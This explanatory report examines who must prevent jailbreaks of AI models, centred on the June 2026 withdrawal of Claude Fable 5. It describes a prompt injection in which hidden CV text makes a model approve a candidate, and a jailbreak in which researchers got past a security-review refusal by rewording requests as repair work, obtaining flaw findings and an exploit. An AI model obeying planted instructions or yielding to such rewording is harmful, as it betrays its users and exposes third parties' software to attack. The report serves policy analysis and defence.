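# Who is responsible for preventing jailbreaks of AI models

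## What jailbreaks are and who can act on them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model, including training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it, and monitoring how people use it. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put safeguards on their models because many of the models' capabilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds vulnerabilities in software can help programmers fix them, but it can also help attackers exploit them.

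The question of who must prevent jailbreaks became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone. The government acted after an urgent report from Amazon, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, the government considered the finding sufficient reason to act, but Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that the same standard would halt every developer's new releases.

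### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a school gives its pupils a tutoring program that explains how to plan an essay but refuses to write one. A pupil finds an odd way of wording her request that gets the program to write her essay on *Macbeth*. This is a jailbreak, and she did it by typing into the same box as everyone else, without breaking into the school's computers or altering the program. A jailbreak is narrow if it unblocks one specific behaviour, such as writing the *Macbeth* essay, and universal if the same technique unblocks a wide range of things the safeguards should block, such as writing any assignment in any subject.

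Sources define a "universal" jailbreak differently, so people can agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether it is universal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account of the June dispute, uses "universal" only for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of several companies' models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the tested areas of misuse, even if it fails in all the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), uses the word for an attack that works across a range of separate queries, and calls an attack "transferable" if it also works on models other than the one on which it was found.

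In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's interest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has put hidden text in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview, and it does. The recruiter typed nothing unusual and ends up with a worse shortlist. This works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next, and nothing inside the model separates instructions from material it should only read. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this completely.

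Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differ in who the attacker is, which matters for assigning responsibility. According to NIST, the user carries out a jailbreak, whereas a third party carries out an indirect prompt injection, such as one hidden in a CV, and the user is often the person harmed. A company that monitors its users closely may catch jailbreaks but will learn little about indirect prompt injections. The terms are not used consistently. The software developer Simon Willison complained in January 2024 that NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts it under "direct prompting attacks", but still uses "direct prompt injection" when it lists the defences.

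### One request, from user to answer

Different organisations often train a model, host it and build products on it. Suppose a small firm sells an assistant that checks computer code. It has no model of its own, so it rents Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models. A programmer at one of the firm's clients pastes in part of a program and asks whether it has security flaws. Anthropic is the developer, AWS the cloud host, the small firm the deployer and the programmer the user. A hospital that runs the finished program owns the system somebody might attack, but it may have no contract with any of the others and may not know they exist.

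Before releasing a model, its developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to make it unlearn dangerous information, and pay experts to attack it. NIST lists all of these measures and has reservations about most of them. For example, cleaning the data may make a model worse at recognising harmful content, and a test measures weakness at one moment and may underestimate attackers who have more time or luck than the testers had. The developer also decides how to release the model. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can run and alter the model, and most safeguards that would apply after release are lost.

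Microsoft divides an AI product into the platform, the application and its use. In the use layer it puts identity checks, device protection, acceptable-use rules and staff training, which are jobs for the user's employer. These measures do little against a malicious user who has no employer, but an employer at least knows who is using the product.

The request goes next to the deployer, whose software adds instructions (the "system prompt") and perhaps some documents before sending everything on. The small firm can inspect what it sends, cap the number of requests, verify customers' identities, and block those who misbehave. It also decides what the model may do besides write text, which strongly affects how much damage prompt injection can do. David C recommends that when a model handles material from some party, its powers be reduced to those one would allow that party. An instruction hidden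 in the code can spoil the code checker's report, and if the checker can also change programs on live servers, the instruction can make it do that too. If a product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

The deployer may also know something that the text of the request does not show. Breaking into a computer system can be a crime or a job the system's owner has paid for. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that for riskier kinds of security work, the difference lies in who is doing it and under what authority. The small firm might have a contract showing that the work is authorized, but Anthropic sees only the prompt. Anthropic says it expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate, so honest security testers would be blocked too.

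The deployer sends the request on to the cloud host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (early June 2026 edition) explains that AWS may run its own automatic checks on requests and answers, including those of other companies' models. It adds that AWS can ask a customer to explain suspicious traffic and can suspend customers who do not reply.

The developer has two more chances to stop a jailbreak at the model itself. It can train the model to refuse, and it can run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Classifiers miss some attacks and also block some harmless requests (false positives). Anthropic says that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page of rules for its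 most capable models, these classifiers run on all traffic, both on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' clouds. A developer that rents out its model this way therefore keeps some control over it even when it runs in another company's data centre.

The answer passes back through the same parties, and the deployer can filter it again and keep a log. David C recommends logging full inputs and outputs and every tool the model tries to use, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and can be detected from the failed ones.

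### The record of past requests

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. A person might ask ten harmless-looking questions over a week that together amount to a plan for an attack, and only someone who kept all ten could notice. On Bedrock, the party able to do this changed twice between June and November 2026.

Before Fable 5, AWS stored neither requests nor answers, let no human look at them, and shared at most some statistics from its classifiers with model makers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using the new model had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, and had no other setting to choose. By November, according to that month's edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself kept all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, allowed its own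 staff to read what the classifiers flagged, and did not share the stored material with Anthropic.

Anthropic is also introducing a scheme that lets some organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until it is ready, eligible customers can choose to have no data retained, an option AWS allows on Bedrock until the end of 2026. Live classifiers still check those customers' requests, but slower checks have no stored record at AWS to work from. These arrangements are reasonable, because a bank or a hospital may have legal duties that make it hard to leave its data with a model company. But they mean that Anthropic, which trained the model and presumably knows best what its misuse looks like, no longer gets the stored Bedrock traffic.

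### Owners of the systems at risk, and governments

Even if every safeguard fails and an attacker obtains a description of a flaw in the hospital's software, the description is useless once the hospital has fixed the flaw. NIST suggests that defenders could use AI tools to find their own weaknesses first. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when flaws are discovered, so it is better to let Fable 5 find flaws that many other models could find anyway. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the model, but the view is an old one among security researchers, and Anthropic cites the US government in support. The argument assumes that the hospital learns of the flaw and has staff who can fix it.

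A government is outside this chain but can act on it at several points. It can test models and their safeguards, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with Fable 5. It can set standards, which are lacking. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed way for developers to judge which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to judge when to step in. A government can also prosecute the thief, whom a developer or a host can only ban. Finally, it can help defenders, as the president's executive order of 2 June 2026 did by setting up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies deal with software flaws.

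It can also issue prohibitions, such as the June order, which went to the developer but also affected companies that used its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies with Fable 5 inside their products could lose service even if their American staff raised no problem under the order. It added that companies might have to control any internal tool that passed requests to the model automatically. Losing service would have forced the small firm with the code checker to find another model over a weekend.

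### What "responsible" can mean

Arguments about jailbreaks often go wrong because people change what they mean by "responsible" partway through. In fire safety, for example, the landlord who fits the smoke alarm, the insurer who pays for fire damage, and the council that writes the fire code are all responsible, but in different ways.

Responsibility can mean doing the preventive work, as when Microsoft writes that security responsibilities generally lie with whoever performs the task. It can also mean answering for the harm, and eventually paying for it. AWS uses this second sense when it tells its customers that they are responsible for what they and their own users put into Bedrock and for what comes out. The small firm could not retrain Fable 5, but AWS's statement concerns who answers for harm between AWS and its customer. The hospital never agreed to it.

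Another task is deciding how much risk is acceptable, which someone does whenever they configure a safeguard. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many more requests that were probably harmless, knowing this would annoy people, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Technical skill alone does not settle how much trouble to honest programmers a given amount of safety is worth. A company can be the only party able to do the preventive work without being the right one to make this judgement, and a government can have every right to make it but no means of building a classifier.

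### Four questions for every case

It helps to ask separately who can prevent the harm, who can see it happening, who pays, and who decides what is safe enough, because the answers can differ. The second question is separate from the first because a party that could stop an attack cannot do so if it never notices it.

In the code checker example, if the "programmer" is really the thief, who has signed up with a stolen card and jailbroken the assistant, several parties could have prevented the harm. Anthropic could have used a better classifier, the small firm could have checked new customers more strictly, and the hospital could have made repairs promptly. Lawyers would also ask which of them was the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. AWS could see a pattern across the thief's requests, as could the small firm if it kept logs, but Anthropic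 would have only what its live classifiers caught. The hospital bears the loss first because its systems stop working, though a court may decide years later who should pay it back. Anthropic decided what was safe enough when it set its classifiers and put Fable 5 on sale, and the government made a different decision three days later.

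## The order to fix or withdraw Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale and released Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If those safeguards failed badly enough, every Fable 5 customer would have something close to Mythos 5.

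Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and that none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it warned at launch that somebody probably would one day. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test of the president's executive order of 2 June.

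Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that the administration had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". It also cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion for controls that some of them already wanted.

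### Amazon's report and its route to the White House

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. The reason is uncertain. Hugo Lowell of WIRED reported that Amazon regularly tests what runs on its systems. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes Lowell but also cites an anonymous source who says the White House asked Amazon to run the test. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it found.

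The public knows about the report mainly through Anthropic and a few outsiders who read it. The most detailed description is by Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers worded the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

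This could help an attacker because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that somebody could use the same process to find weaknesses in another person's software. Anthropic reported on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, the company had written only of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that the model had identified. Moussouris does not mention an exploit, but she may have meant this code when she wrote of test scripts, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

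There are conflicting accounts of how the report reached the government, all based on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They said the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. The Financial Times, which thezvi quotes, dated Jassy's conversation to Friday and understood that he had raised broad concerns about advanced models rather than anything specific to Anthropic. According to Lowell, Jassy called Bessent on Friday after failing to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On the record, Amazon says only that governments often ask its advice about security risks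 and that it does not discuss those conversations.

If Jassy was describing a weakness of all leading models, officials applied a general warning to one company. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has named them, and Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

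White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), citing three people briefed on the matter, reports that the NSA told them Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, and that this prompted the restrictions. The NSA has not published its reasoning. The dispute was over how much a user could do once the guardrails were gone, and the conclusion WIRED reports does not address that.

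### Friday 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday and failed to persuade it to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without offering details. Herrera and Nolan write that the government told Anthropic to either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If the Anthropic source is right, the company could only decide whether to withdraw the models, because 90 minutes would hardly have been enough to build and test a fix.

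The Washington Examiner, citing Politico, reported that Amodei argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not free the model from its guardrails. The officials were unconvinced. One official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

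At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports that until further notice Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere or transfer it to any "foreign person" "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The developer Willison (2026) ran a script to detect when Fable 5 stopped answering, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m.

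### Why a rule about foreigners shut the model off for everyone

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and usually changes them by proposing a rule and inviting comments. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) calls it unprecedented to extend the controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

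The controls also apply inside the United States, to what the law calls a "deemed export". If an engineer in Ohio shows the plans for a controlled turbine to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence, the law treats the plans as having gone to India, even though they never left the building. Applied to Fable 5, the same rule covers a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it cut off everyone.

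Lutnick may have intended this. When Amodei told him that evening that the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. That intention would explain why the order used a licence requirement for foreigners, an otherwise odd remedy for a jailbreak. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign spy can, so the requirement was a useful defence only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart and so could not block foreigners alone.

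A nationality rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, and some reports suggest that officials had these in mind. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report, based on one unnamed person, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. thezvi writes that The Verge later traced the story to a brief incident from weeks before.

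The legal difficulty is that Anthropic does not send its models to customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The model's weights**, another word for its parameters. They are the technology itself and fit the law best, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would reach only foreign employees, including perhaps some of the researchers who could fix the problem.
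- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon.
- **Any use of the running model.** Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that this is an export at all. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, and he takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover it.

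Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem with controlling use in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights or the source code. The essay considers a likely government reply, that people can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chat with a model a release.

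Lutnick's choice of provision adds to the doubt. He cited a section on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military uses he feared. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was plausible on its face. After its publication, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Another company sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied, and thezvi argues that it could probably have won in court but that suing would have ended any chance of a settlement.

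The letter's main advantage for the government was speed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter or needed to. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration, which had chosen a voluntary review scheme only ten days before. The speed also caused problems for the government. Two unnamed people described the effect on the NSA to Defense One (2026), and one said some of its analysts had learned on Friday that they would lose Mythos.

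### The government's case

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's case publicly on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He denied any connection with the company's earlier quarrels with the government. Sacks said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is not a first-hand account of the calls.

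This case is strong because of how Anthropic itself described the model. The company had said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and it sold Fable 5 on the basis of the barrier between the two. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that the Amazon researchers obtained only modest results. Before rejecting this argument, thezvi compares it to saying that a keeper should worry when a bear gets out of its cage, even if it eats only two flowers.

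Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A senior official speaking to Fox Business used the word "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because an official may take an executive's argument that a finding is trivial as a refusal to deal with it.

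Kessler gave the most authoritative statement of the government's reasons in July, when he told the House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, but didn't describe any particular test.

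WIRED reported on 17 June that officials considered the jailbreak Anthropic's problem to fix. In their view, CAISI and the NSA did not have the staff to chase every jailbreak, and developers should search for jailbreaks themselves and report them. This division of labour is sensible, since Anthropic controls the model and its classifiers and earns the money from sales. But the staff shortage also limits how well the government can judge what developers report, which increases the need for an agreed standard of severity, something that was lacking at the time.

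### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tried to reproduce the Amazon findings with other models, and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. It says every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker ones, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, attackers could still get the ability that the report described from other models, without a jailbreak, after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

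Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but others who read the report came to similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote that it contained "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction, as TechSpot (2026) reported. He also organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. Moussouris says her colleagues signed without having read the report, so most of the signatures are weaker evidence about what it contained.

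The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, while the government feared what somebody else might obtain with the same technique. thezvi proposes testing this on real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cannot. People who do not know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with the Amazon technique and others using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable 5 users did better, that would suggest the technique unlocks dangerous capabilities the other two models lack. thezvi expects they would do no better, because the hard part of an attack is combining several flaws into a working whole, and the technique left that work to the human. Neither side is known to have run such a test that week.

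Anthropic's second argument was that the same standard would halt all new releases, since every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. (The next section covers how far developers can prevent jailbreaks.) This is a good argument against a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, but a weaker one against a rule that applies only to models as capable as Mythos, or only to developers who decline to fix a jailbreak after learning of it.

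Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass. Programmers who defend software need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thought Fable 5 was doing this as intended. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

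Her prediction was half right. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique almost every time, but it admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. As for her independence, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The administration's reported objection to her was political and does not rebut her reading of the report. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse.

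Some critics therefore doubted that security was the real motive. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls, and asked whether "something else" was driving the decision, CyberScoop reported. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged these doubts by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The evidence does not settle the question, because officials could have been both hostile to Anthropic and sincerely alarmed by what they took to be a leak of Mythos's abilities.

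### Whether Anthropic should have withdrawn the model

thezvi considers the jailbreak claim nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have complied when the government first called. He reasons that a company that depends on the government's goodwill should take the model down and argue afterwards. He also thinks complying would set a useful precedent, because the government may some day ask a developer to withdraw a model for a good reason that it cannot explain in an hour, and it would help if developers were already in the habit of withdrawing first and asking questions later. He makes an exception if the company knows that officials are acting in bad faith and that the model might never return.

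According to thezvi, the policy writer Dean Ball blames both sides. Ball thinks Anthropic should have understood that the supposedly voluntary federal review system was not voluntary in practice, and that officials saw the release itself as a move against them. thezvi rejects the second point because Anthropic had given notice of the release and no official had publicly criticised the decision to go ahead.

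The case for a temporary withdrawal seems strong to the extent that withdrawal does little harm and can be reversed. A few days without Fable 5 would have annoyed customers, who could still use Anthropic's older models, whereas a real leak of Mythos's abilities might have done lasting harm. Anthropic ended up losing both models for longer than that. But if companies complied every time officials called, officials would have a power that no legislature had granted and no court could easily review. One person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Rozenshtein notes that Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis of third-party assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The call on 12 June came with no such assessment or protection.

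### One jailbreak or all of them

On Monday 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met government researchers at the Commerce Department. WIRED reported that the talks ended that day with the controls still in place. A person briefed on the talks said the department was willing to find a way to bring Fable 5 back, probably on condition that Anthropic "fully" resolved the jailbreak concerns. Herrera and Nolan write that the two sides were at an impasse by Tuesday, and the dispute was still unresolved on Wednesday 17 June, when Amodei and President Trump sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France.

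The meaning of "fully" matters a great deal. According to the headline of WIRED's 17 June report, officials wanted Anthropic to make jailbreaks impossible. Herrera and Nolan also mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. A 15 June Axios article, which Willison quotes, lists a model immune to jailbreaks as one option for ending the dispute, but adds that perfect resistance may be unattainable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might instead be settled by an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling safe. If the government would have accepted that, it was not treating immunity as a firm requirement.

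Sacks, the only person to have described the demand publicly under his own name, described a much narrower one, to fix the single bypass that Amazon had found. His account is supported by the view WIRED attributed to officials on 17 June, that developers should keep looking for jailbreaks and reporting them, which would make little sense if officials expected there to be none. The government also lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the technique in the Amazon report, even though Anthropic still maintained that no model could resist every jailbreak. Officials therefore probably asked on 12 June for a fix to one jailbreak, and some of them probably spoke more broadly to reporters during the talks.

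Even the narrow demand was ambiguous. Fixing a jailbreak can mean blocking a particular way of asking, which a developer can often do with a new classifier, or preventing the model from doing the same thing however anyone asks. Here the model was finding and repairing flaws in code, so the second kind of fix would have removed much of its value to programmers, as Moussouris warned. Amodei may have thought that officials wanted the second kind while they thought they were asking for the first, and nothing either side has published shows that anyone defined "fix" before the deadline.

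## How far a developer can prevent jailbreaks

Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model impervious to jailbreaks. Even if that is true, developers have a lot of control over how hard a jailbreak is to find. Experts needed ten minutes to break one model, using a publicly known trick, but more than seven hours to break another. What one can reasonably demand of a developer depends on how much of this difference comes from its own efforts and how much the extra protection hinders honest users.

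### Layers of safeguards

Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several at once, which security engineers call defence in depth. The most basic layer, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, does little on its own against a persistent attacker. Anthropic set an automated attacker on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with no classifier to block cyber requests. The attacker got it to complete most of a set of short hacking tasks, according to the *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Anthropic's Fable 5.

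Fable 5 adds classifiers that work in two stages. First, a "probe" estimates whether the conversation is dangerous, using internal values the model computes as it processes and generates text. The model has to compute these values anyway, so the probe takes little extra compute and Anthropic can run it on all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained for this job, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only triggers the second check.

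Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse in stored traffic after conversations end. CMOtech UK reports that Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 to help it find such patterns, including new jailbreaks, and to reduce false positives. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* points out that paying users of earlier models could opt out of retention, an option that regulated industries needed.

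Layers help most when they miss different requests. Suppose a model's training lets through one dangerous request in ten and a classifier misses one in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets past both. But a request that sounds innocent may get past both, and then the second layer adds little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the kind of system that Fable 5 uses. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

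### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Setting that score lower blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

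To decide what belongs in the margin, Anthropic sorts uses of the model in cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or spreading malware | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually for its owner), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
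| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow it, apart from false positives |

The prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders.

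The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to the low-risk requests that Anthropic was blocking out of caution. Anthropic says that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June was this minor, including the one Amazon found. However, the margin does not protect against a technique that makes a very dangerous request look clearly safe.

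The boundary between high and low risk is also hard to apply because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. When a programmer pastes in code and asks what is wrong with it, nobody knows yet how hard the flaw is to find. The classifier has to estimate this from the request and from the answer as it is generated.

### Measured resistance

UK AISI's results are the best independent evidence because it has attacked the safeguards of many companies' models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report also compares attempts to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. Testers broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but they needed more than 7 hours to break the newer one and had to invent a technique. AISI expects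 that a novice would take far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, and it measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or usable by a beginner.

AISI attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI also found that a single model could be well defended against biological misuse but much easier to jailbreak for other purposes. One reason it gives is that categories with few innocent uses are easier to defend. Cybersecurity has many innocent uses, since programmers look for flaws in code every day, so it should be harder to defend than biology. The 7-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how long Fable 5's cyber safeguards should last.

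The most detailed evidence from a developer comes from Anthropic's researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system in which one classifier checked requests and another checked answers. The classifiers were trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules defining what is harmful and what is allowed. The developer can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. The system needed 23% more computing power, which made it expensive to use, and it refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

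The 2026 version checks each answer together with the request that led to it, and uses the low-compute probe described above. To test it, Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as detailed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one technique that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight. On a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse.

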